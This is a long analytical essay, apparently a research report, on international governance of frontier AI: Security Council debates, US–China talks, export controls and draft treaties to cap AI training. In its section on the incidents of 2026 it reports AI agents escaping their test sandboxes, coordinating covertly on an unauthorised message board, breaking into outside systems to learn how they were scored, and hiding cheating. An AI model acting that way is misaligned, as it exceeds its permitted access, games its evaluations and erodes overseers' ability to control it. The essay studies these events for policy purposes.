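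China told the same meeting that the world urgently needed a consensus on global governance of AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025). Britain's deputy prime minister, David Lammy, warned in *We must ensure AI strengthens peace and security* that "superintelligence is on the horizon". The United Nations summary of the debate records that he saw only one way forward, "resilience", which means coping with a technology rather than limiting it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, an expert speaker, argued that countries that did not trust each other would need technology to verify AI agreements, as they had for nuclear ones. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025) includes a transcript.

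Members broadly agreed by then that the misuse of AI could threaten international peace. They disagreed on whether the Council should act on it, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some wanted the Council to anticipate new threats, while others preferred the General Assembly and specialised forums. Russia worried that Council action would pre-empt two of these forums, a working group on the security of information technology and an expert group on autonomous weapons. Both worked by consensus, so Russia could block a result there as easily as in the Council.

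Members had also held informal meetings outside the Council's official agenda. Albania and the United Arab Emirates organised one in December 2023 on AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation (Security Council Report, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 31 December 2025, Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece, of which only France was a permanent member, issued a joint statement on AI's promise and risks for international security (Stimson Center, *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*).

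The General Assembly moved faster, perhaps because its resolutions are recommendations and nobody can veto them. In August 2025 it set the terms for a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel supplies evidence and the dialogue lets every country speak, but neither can impose restrictions.

### The incidents of 2026

The first three meetings dealt mostly with what people might do with AI. In July 2026, the behavior of the systems themselves also became a concern. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The agents escaped their isolated test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face reconstructed the incident and counted about 17,600 actions by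 the agents over five days, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*.

The agents had coordinated the attack through an unauthorised message board. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, later wrote that the agents had broken in to steal the answers to their test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

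OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in an earlier incident, in May, at RubyGems, a public library of software. Anthropic, another leading American developer, reported four cases in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during similar tests. It had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

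The damage was small compared with the wars and massacres that had led the Council to find threats to the peace in the 1990s. But both companies had promised to secure their models, and the same behaviour in a more capable system could do much more harm.

### Why France brought the matter to the Council

France held the Council's presidency in September 2026 and called a ministerial meeting for the 23rd, chaired by Barrot. It was the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the French argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it gives more people access to expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons.

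Barrot gave a second reason in an article a month later, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (Puel 2026). He said the summer's incidents had shown that models could act outside the limits their designers intended, and that France considered this a real threat and serious enough for the Council to take up. He added that governments would be naive to think they knew of every incident. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics.

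The argument about weapons expertise has the firmer precedent. In 2004 the Council ordered every state to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and a rule against using AI to help terrorists get these weapons would be a modest extension. Loss of control is harder to fit into the Council's past practice because the immediate targets of any measure would be lawful companies in powerful countries, not terrorists or smugglers. In the summer's incidents, the companies were American.

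At least one elected member supported a broad reading of the Council's role. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, said any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council". Brown also warned against over-regulation and under-regulation.

### What Bengio and the company heads asked for

Bengio, by then co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, told the Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". He said recent AI agents had escaped containment, attacked other systems and changed their answers to hide cheating. He acknowledged that many people suspected the companies' warnings were a marketing stunt, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He warned of catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control.

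Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared system for reporting incidents, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for governments to license frontier AI. Companies often argue that competition prevents them from slowing down, but Bengio said that "the race is not a law of nature" and that they could slow down if they chose to.

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic supported international cooperation too. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone" and recalled that rival countries had cooperated before when faced with a powerful new technology, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists Altman's proposals, which include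 common standards for measuring what frontier systems can do, rapid reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and technical experts to share newly found threats. Altman also said that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they could keep it safe.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Council that AI, if badly managed, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole". He proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He said governments would also need ways to assess frontier systems and check that others were keeping their commitments. He wanted common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a duty to notify others of incidents that affect global security.

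Clément Delangue runs Hugging Face, which was hit in the July attack. He wanted companies to share the full records of what their agents do, and argued that the greatest danger was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He recommended open-source AI as a remedy. He may be right, but his company's business is hosting open-source models.

Most of these proposals concern information, and the rest vary in how much they would limit frontier development. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would require the major powers to give up little, because they have already renounced biological weapons by treaty. Licensing would require them to give up much more, because an authority could refuse permission for a new system. Altman's test could be as strict as licensing or have almost no effect, depending on who judges the evidence. He presented it in his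 speech as a rule for companies.

### The permanent members' positions

**The United States** sent Kratsios again. He accepted that AI was advancing quickly but said this was no reason to pause development or restrict it through new global governance structures. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said the United States was taking its own steps towards safe development and remained committed to diplomacy, according to RT's *Советник Трампа выступил против глобального контроля над ИИ* (2026), which relays a Russian news agency's report. Trump was blunter that week, calling AI oversight a "globalist scheme". *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) reported this as Altman and Amodei were on their way to the UN to ask for oversight.

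**China** took nearly the opposite position. Fu Cong called for solidarity and equal attention to development and security. He warned against "digital hegemony" and said AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more open-source cooperation and said technology companies should submit to public regulation.

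**Russia's** deputy ambassador said that reducing the risks of AI meant above all keeping humans in control of what it does, and that each state should decide on those controls itself, according to a paraphrase in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026), a report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The deputy ambassador also said that any international dialogue should be between governments, open to all and based on consensus.

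Britain's foreign secretary, Miliband, said in the same report governments had to ensure AI was safe, make its developers transparent and prepare better for accidents. He said the benefits of AI would come only with regulation in place.

**France** supported common rules most strongly. Barrot said AI's capabilities should grow no faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and build a global governance system.

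Russia was closer to the United States than to China on who should make the rules, because Russia and the United States both wanted national governments to decide. Russia's demand for consensus would also let every state block an international rule, a much wider veto than the Council's. India had similarly argued for another forum when the Council considered climate change in 2021.

Nobody at the meeting had to vote, so stating these positions committed members to little, but the positions do suggest which draft resolutions might be viable. France and Britain would probably support a resolution against terrorists' use of AI, and the other three permanent members gave no obvious reason to oppose one. The United States would almost certainly veto a resolution creating an international authority over frontier developers.

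### What Washington and Beijing agreed directly

The two governments have made more progress in direct talks. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and China complained there about American restrictions. On 16 November 2024 President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They signed no treaty, but both governments included the affirmation in their written summaries of the meeting, so each could later quote the other's text.

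The Lima statement was easy to accept because neither government had said it wanted to let a machine launch its missiles. The statement did not rule out using AI to sort warnings of an attack or recommend a response, and a leader with a few minutes to decide might depend heavily on that advice. Two years later Guterres was still warning that integrating AI into nuclear command and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe".

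Trump and Xi met in late September 2026, days after Kratsios had warned the Council about global governance. They agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents and on a continuing dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation calls the deal "narrow", and it does not limit what American or Chinese companies may build. After the summer's break-ins, it was easy to imagine an American company's agents breaking into a Chinese network and Beijing mistaking this for a deliberate attack. The deal addresses that danger by giving Washington a way to explain quickly what had happened.

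Such a channel depends on both sides agreeing on what to report. Bengio had just asked governments for a common definition of an incident. Without one, either government can decide that an embarrassing event doesn't count. Governments also can't report incidents that companies haven't told them about.

The superpowers had started in a similar way. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, and in August they signed the test ban. The hotline restricted no weapons. The test ban had already been under negotiation for years, so the sequence shows only that a modest step can come before a larger one.

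In November 2026 the two sides talked again in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary reported afterwards that they had reached an understanding on keeping humans in military decisions. If China understood it in the same way, this goes further than the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the evidence is the secretary's spoken account, not a signed text. The account leaves open which decisions count and how much a human must do, so an officer who approves a computer's list of targets in a few seconds could literally satisfy the understanding.

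China had given little sign of wanting to keep AI out of its armed forces. In June 2026 its disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). He called for responsible use. Guterres told the Council in November that algorithms were reportedly shaping more and more life-and-death decisions in current wars. An understanding that requires a human somewhere in the process would easily fit the plans of both the United States and China.

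### Competition between the two powers

While the United States and China talked, each also tried to gain an advantage over the other. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines for making them, and it tightened the rules in 2023. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, could sell one of its more powerful chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

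Export controls are a third-party restriction that the United States can impose without the Council. They slow a rival while leaving American developers free to continue. This gives Washington a limited outside option, since it depends on allies that make chips and chip-making machines, and it cannot stop Chinese companies from training models on the chips they have. The H200 decision also showed that the controls were open to bargaining. That makes them a possible concession in future talks, but it also gives Beijing reason to suspect that their purpose is commercial as well as protective.

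The United States has been gathering partners for this competition. In June 2026 it held the second summit of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity there and said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes his alternative as "innovation sovereignty", built on partnerships among free-market economies. China isn't a candidate for the group, which therefore offers it little reason to accept limits.

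Chinese companies have responded partly by releasing open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka estimated that the best of them, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on 3 December 2026. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

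Open-weight models make third-party restrictions much harder to enforce. A uranium supplier can refuse the next shipment, but Moonshot cannot take back a model that thousands of people have already copied. The Council could order states to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, but such a model might be freely available before anyone agreed on the rule. A developer can still reduce the risk before release. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). That was still far above its predecessor's 33%.

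China's support at the Council for open-source cooperation matches its companies' strategy of releasing free models, which win users abroad and put pressure on American companies that charge for access. Many poorer countries may welcome these models anyway, since they have few other ways to get advanced AI on their own terms.

The United States has not opposed all restrictions either. In June 2026, the month of Helberg's speech, US government action took two American models offline for 18 days. Washington can evidently interrupt its own developers without the Council or Beijing, and at the UN it objected to letting anyone else make that decision.

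### Coalitions without both powers

Other governments have tried to move ahead. On 9 November 2026 France's president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about 50 participants, in Paris and online, including heads of government, researchers and the leaders of major AI companies. His three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*, were independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers.

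The resulting text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), acknowledges that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. It cites the Council's September meeting among the efforts it builds on. Its first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods that keep pace with the technology.

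Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed Macron's Paris Call, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, 2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The call provides for outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but it sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

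The companies' signatures may matter more than those of the six governments, because OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the systems the call covers. They can open their models to outside testers without waiting for Washington. But they can also stop, and a company that finds the promise burdensome will be competing with Google and Meta, which never made it. The United States, which has the most power to make American companies keep the promise, has not endorsed the text.

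Britain hopes to involve both powers. After the Paris meeting, it said it wanted to take international AI standards to the G20, the group of major economies, which it will chair in 2027 (Libnanews, *Sécurité internationale de l’IA*, 2026). On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, all absent from the Paris Call. But it works by consensus, so any one of them can weaken the text, much as an anticipated veto can weaken a resolution in the Council.

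Burnham's government has not yet gone much further at home. A parliamentary committee asked in September for a British law on AI, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). That order is understandable for a country with fewer frontier developers than the United States, but it means Britain is asking others to accept principles that it has not yet made binding on itself.

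Guterres made the broadest appeal, calling on countries on 23 November to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Council that governments needed common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for evaluating and verifying their risks. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) quotes his view that AI companies must be held accountable, as companies in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy are. He described an "uncontrolled race" driven by commercial interests and geopolitical rivalry, and said the countries with the greatest AI capabilities had the greatest responsibility.

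His deadline may have little effect. In September 2025 he asked the Council for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the following year, and in November 2026 he was still asking governments to begin negotiating one. His term as Secretary-General also ends on 31 December 2026, so someone else will have to pursue the framework for most of the year he has allowed.

Demand for action has grown. AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That is a much wider base than the African campaign against South Africa had in the 1970s, but the African governments agreed on a target and on what they wanted done to it. On AI, some countries mainly want safety rules, while others fear being shut out of the technology.

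### How far to believe the stated positions

The public contrast between a cooperative China and an obstructive United States is probably too simple. Gold (2026) notes in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" set him apart even from Xi. But China has an interest in asking for global rules while American companies lead, because limits on the most advanced systems would bind those companies first and give Chinese ones time to catch up. Gromyko's 1946 disarmament proposal had a similar appeal for Moscow.

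China could also expect the United States to refuse, so calling for global rules carried little risk, much as Soviet support for sanctions on South Africa had. Fu Cong's language about hegemony and shared assets suited an audience of developing countries.

Even so, there are reasons to think the Chinese position is more than propaganda. Since 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to its public to undergo security assessments and register their systems. Those rules are largely about political control of what chatbots tell people, not about preventing an agent from escaping its test environment. But they show that the government is willing to restrain its own AI companies. The ruling party also values control, so it has obvious reasons to fear AI systems that nobody controls.

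The American position is also less settled than it sounds. The administration that rejected global governance agreed to an incident channel with China within days, and had already interrupted two models at home. Its refusal may be partly a bargaining position, or Washington may see a real difference between a deal it can leave and an institution that could overrule it. The reversal between December 2024 and September 2025 suggests that another election could change the policy again. But a future president might still be reluctant to give up an American lead, whatever they thought of the UN.

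France, Britain and Russia have less to lose from limits on frontier AI because few of the leading developers are theirs. Their views are therefore weak evidence of how they would act if such limits fell mainly on them. China's views are not much better evidence, because no draft has yet required it to choose between global rules and the growth of its own companies.

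## What would have to change before the major powers jointly limited AI

The hope that the Council's turnaround could repeat itself with AI rests on three premises:

1. Rivalry between the great powers stopped the Security Council from imposing sanctions, and once the rivalry eased, the Council imposed many.
2. Rivalry between the United States and China could ease in a similar way.
3. Joint limits on AI are so similar to sanctions that governments able to agree on one could agree on the other.

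If all three hold, a thaw between Washington and Beijing should lead to joint limits on AI.

Cold War rivalry only partly explains why the Security Council imposed so few sanctions before 1990. The change in Soviet policy made the sanctions on Iraq possible, and the Council sanctioned eleven more targets by the end of 1999. But Western powers vetoed sixteen of the seventeen sanctions drafts that failed between 1970 and 1988, mostly to protect trade and investment in South Africa. After the thaw, the United States still used its veto to protect Israel. Easier relations let the Council act only against governments that no permanent member wanted to protect.

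A thaw between the United States and China is possible but hard to predict. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November the two leaders discussed tariff reductions of about $60 billion and agreed to maintain a trade truce. It adds that Washington had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. In the late 1980s both superpowers wanted to get out of expensive conflicts abroad, whereas Washington and Beijing now both expect to gain from AI. A thaw may not be necessary, though, since the superpowers signed the test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis.

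The argument fails where it compares AI limits to sanctions. Sanctions fell on much weaker states, required little sacrifice from the permanent members and did not bring foreign inspectors into their factories. A cap on frontier AI would stop American and Chinese companies from doing what they most want to do, and each government would have to let the other check compliance. Good relations among three Western governments did not stop them from vetoing sanctions on South Africa when the measures came close to restricting Western banks. Even friendly relations between Washington and Beijing might therefore not produce a cap.

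### Three kinds of agreement

The comparison works better for some AI agreements than for others.

| Agreement | Whom it restricts | Closest precedent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and weaker states | Third parties | Non-Proliferation Treaty, resolution 1540 | Nobody can recall an open-weight model |
| Banning AI-aided biological weapons | Everybody, but only from doing what the major powers have already renounced | Biological Weapons Convention | A promise about use is hard to check |
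| Capping frontier development | Mainly the United States and China | SALT I, INF Treaty | Inspections may expose secrets |

The history of sanctions is a good guide only to the first row of the table. The permanent five could negotiate among themselves a rule against terrorists' use of AI, as they did with resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction, but enforcing it would be harder. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025) estimate that 50 to 100 models had already exceeded their proposed cap on training computation by mid-2025. Developers had released many of these models openly. The researchers conclude that governments can't stop people from using such models but could stop them from making large improvements, because those take many chips.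 A third-party restriction would therefore work better on chips than on models. China might support chip controls on other countries, but it is unlikely to support the current American ones, which restrict China itself.

A ban on AI-aided biological weapons would be almost as easy to agree on. Governments could make it checkable by also requiring developers to test their models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, gives the example of a rule that developers must measure how much a new frontier model increases access to weapons of mass destruction and, if the risk looks unmanageable, reduce it before wide release. Such a rule could delay American and Chinese products, so it would already be a modest mutual restriction.

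Arms treaties, unlike sanctions, offer a precedent for the major powers capping their own AI development. Some set numerical limits, much as a cap on computation would. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited the superpowers' underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the size of warships and required the signatories to scrap dozens of them, so great powers have occasionally given up weapons they valued.

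### Could either power stop the other?

In Voeten's model, a superpower can extract a compromise if it could get what it wants by acting alone and tolerate the consequences. For frontier AI, the unilateral option that matters is halting the rival's work, because a government that could do this would have little reason to limit its own.

The United States comes closer to having that option. But after four years of export controls, Chinese developers are still only months behind. Washington could go further and sabotage or bomb Chinese data centres. Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and the air strikes on Iran in June 2025. However, Iran went on enriching uranium for years after Stuxnet, and China, unlike Iran, has nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

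China's options are weaker. It could threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, but that would risk a war with the United States and leave American companies with the chips they already own.

Suppose that 0 on Voeten's line means only China stops, 1 means only the United States stops, and the present race is at 0.5. The race leaves each country 0.5 short of its ideal. Either would lose far more than that by forcing the other to stop, so neither can credibly threaten to do it. Each will also refuse any deal that moves the outcome towards the other's ideal. The model therefore predicts deadlock if each country wants only an advantage over the other.

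### If both fear the race

The prediction changes if both governments think an unrestrained race is worse than a limit. If the line now measures how fast frontier AI advances, one government might prefer a pace of 0 and the other a pace of 1, while the race runs at 1.3. Their losses, measured as the distance from the pace each prefers, are 1.3 and 0.3. Slowing to 0.8 would cut those losses to 0.8 and 0.2, so both would gain and neither would need to threaten the other. The less cautious government would accept slowing to any pace above 0.7.

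Voeten's model assumes that governments keep their agreements, but with AI each would have reason to cheat. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models this problem as a game between the United States and China. Both gain if both hold back, but a country that holds back alone is exposed. Each is also tempted to advance in secret, and a race remains a stable outcome even when both would prefer a deal.

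The following payoffs are invented to show why. The American payoff comes first in each cell.

| | China holds back | China advances |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States advances** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If each expects the other to advance, holding back yields 0 instead of 2, so both race. A deal is worth 3 to each, but a successful cheat gets 4. If the other side notices in time and resumes its own work, the cheat gets only 2. With a probability *p* of a timely response, cheating is worth:

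4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p*

This falls below 3 once *p* exceeds 50%. A deal can therefore hold without a world police force if each side would probably discover cheating early enough to catch up.

The time available to respond to a secret project depends on how much progress the project must make to get ahead. The same paper applies its test to a scenario called Plan A, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035 and restart in 2040. If systems at that level could do AI research, a country that cheated might need very little time to get ahead. An earlier pause would probably leave more time to respond, but governments would have to accept it when the danger was less obvious.

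### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher and colleagues have written the most detailed draft agreement to cap AI. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, and they accept that this might take decades. A council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would run it.

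The limits would apply to the total number of calculations in a training run. Runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations would be illegal, those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model of the time, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the cap would have been below what companies were already using.

Owners would have 120 days to move any cluster more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips into a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and take about a week to do 10²² calculations, so an illegal run on the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring would take nearly two years.

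The draft also bans research that would make frontier AI more capable. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10²² calculations would match a run of 10²⁴ today, making the cap useless.

Scher and colleagues admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign this. They therefore sketch a staged path:

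1. The two leaders issue a declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips.
2. They open secure channels, report their most consequential systems to each other every year in confidence, and give notice of large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them.
4. They put the full agreement into force.
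5. Researchers work on making superintelligence safe.
6. The world builds it under continued supervision.

The incident channel of September 2026 belongs to the second stage. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. The hardest step is from the second stage to the third, because it is the first that requires either government to give up more than information.

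### Six conditions

The conditions below would probably have to be met in roughly this order. Governments won't admit inspectors to guard against a danger they don't believe in, and negotiating penalties has little point before the rest of a deal exists.

| Condition | What would show change |
|---|---|
| Shared belief in the danger | Both governments describe the same danger in a signed text, and each delays a model of its own because of it |
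| Verification that does not expose secrets | Inspectors from both countries test a method together in working data centres on each side |
| Compensation | Washington offers Beijing chips in return for checks on how it uses them |
| A cost to staying out | The main chip-making countries agree to supply only states that accept the limits |
| Terms of exit | Negotiators exchange drafts on how long a cap would last and who could end it |
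| Enforcement that a violator cannot veto | Each country accepts that its permission to run large data centres lapses unless the other renews it |

### Shared belief in the danger

Xi and Trump do not yet describe the danger of AI in the same way. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They then agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that both had a strong interest in superintelligence but had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance. That interest could just as well be in building it first. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI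 risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a shared risk but expected the competition to continue.

American voters are more worried about AI than their president is. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The post lists many possible reasons, including job losses and data centres' electricity use. The poll is weak evidence of support for a cap, because a voter who opposes a local data centre may not support letting Chinese inspectors into others.

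### Verification that does not expose secrets

Baker and colleagues divide the problem in two. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared data centres do what their owners report, and that nobody is running undeclared ones. They propose six methods, each of which could eventually provide evidence on its own:

- Security features inside AI chips could record what the chips do.
- Devices on the cables between chips could check the traffic against the declared use.
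- Sensors could measure power use and show whether the declared work accounts for it.
- Whistleblowers could report violations.
- Inspectors could interview staff.
- Governments could use their own intelligence services.

Only the methods that rely on people are close to ready, and nobody knows how well they would work against a determined government. The technical methods would probably be easy to evade until engineers solve a long list of problems.

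Very large data centres are the easiest to detect. Scher and colleagues write that a site with more than 10,000 H100 chips usually has a large footprint, its own electrical substation and a distinctive heat signature, all visible to satellites. Governments could count such sites much as the superpowers counted missile launchers in 1972. Sixteen H100s use only about 11 kilowatts, too little for satellites to detect.

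Seeing a data centre isn't enough to tell whether it is training a new model or running an old one. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, found that most methods for answering such questions needed years of further research. Physical access could often replace the missing technology, as they argue, but inspectors might also see model designs worth stealing, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman identified in arms control.

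One of Scher and Thiergart's proposals gets around this rather well. Engineers could give a group of, say, 128 chips fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link would carry enough data for the group to answer users' questions, but not enough for it to usefully join a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the equipment but not the code. The scanner at the Soviet missile factory worked on the same principle.

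Research is much harder to check than training. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a finding that developers could have made about half the innovations in two leading models with fewer than eight H100 chips. He considers work on that scale effectively undetectable. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to find.

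Scher lists 28 ways to look for banned research, including undercover operations, resident auditors and software that reviews code. He guesses that criminal penalties would reduce frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

AI systems that do research themselves will make inspection harder. Inspectors can interview a few thousand human experts, but anyone can copy a capable model, and a small one may run on an ordinary computer. Monitoring AI systems closely would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

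Verification is therefore not ready for the full draft agreement, though it is closer to ready for a simpler rule on very large training runs. Diplomacy is further behind. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how even that pledge would work.

### Compensation

The leading country would lose more under a cap than the country behind it, and Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American technological lead. China might have to offer Washington something in return on another matter, such as trade. The Shenzhen summit covered farm purchases, tariffs and AI, so the two governments are at least used to bargaining over them at the same time.

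China most obviously wants chips, but they are an awkward side payment because China could use them to break the cap. Baker and colleagues suggest a way around this problem. If Washington could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and American companies could sell more. This arrangement would reward China for accepting checks and test the checks on a limited scale.

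So far, the major powers are moving away from joint limits on AI. Stan reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) that the May talks in Beijing produced no signed agreement, and that in September 2026 the chips Washington had licensed for sale to China had still not been delivered. BigGo Finance also reported tighter controls in November.

Companies would want compensation too. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy their chips, or let them keep the chips in monitored centres with subsidised electricity. The US Constitution already requires the government to pay for property it takes.

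### A cost to staying out

Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. A pact would therefore need a way to bring in other countries, or at least slow them down.

The draft would deny advanced chips and the machines that make them to any state outside the agreement. This is probably its most practical provision, since few companies make either. But the provision depends on Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state, so the draft proposes an arrangement like the one under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

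Nothing comparable would bring in the United States or China. Both are so large that punishing either would also hurt the countries that tried, and US allies control much of the chip supply. The two would have to join mainly because they feared what would happen if neither did. At present they face no penalty for staying out, and the governments that signed the Paris Call have no way to impose one.

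### Terms of exit

Governments join a treaty more readily if they can leave it, but an easy exit protects the remaining members less. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a cap on frontier AI, and compares the exit clauses of earlier arms and environmental treaties. None of these treaties specifies conditions under which it would have achieved its purpose and would end. They mostly regulate how a dissatisfied member can leave.

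| | Draft agreement (Scher and colleagues) | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| Who decides when to relax the cap | The United States and China, by consensus | The parties, on conditions that a new organisation proposes during the five years |
| If they cannot agree | The cap stays | The parties extend it by two years or end it |
| Notice to withdraw | Twelve months | Four months |
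| Duties of a state that leaves | Give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making machines | None specified |

Finke bases the four months on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far. If a country outside the agreement suddenly obtained enough chips to compete, members would need to be free of the agreement by the time that country had built a data centre. If no outsider could compete, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

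The history of sanctions shows why the third row of the table matters. The sanctions on Iraq had no end date, so any permanent member could keep them in place, but those on Mali expired when Russia blocked their renewal. The draft agreement would let the more cautious power keep the cap forever, while Finke's plan would let the less cautious one end it by refusing an extension. Finke's terms would be much easier to sign, particularly for a government unsure how dangerous AI will be.

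The duties the draft places on a departing state seem unrealistic. A government that leaves because it believes its supreme interests are at stake is unlikely to hand over its most valuable computers before it goes.

### Enforcement that a violator cannot veto

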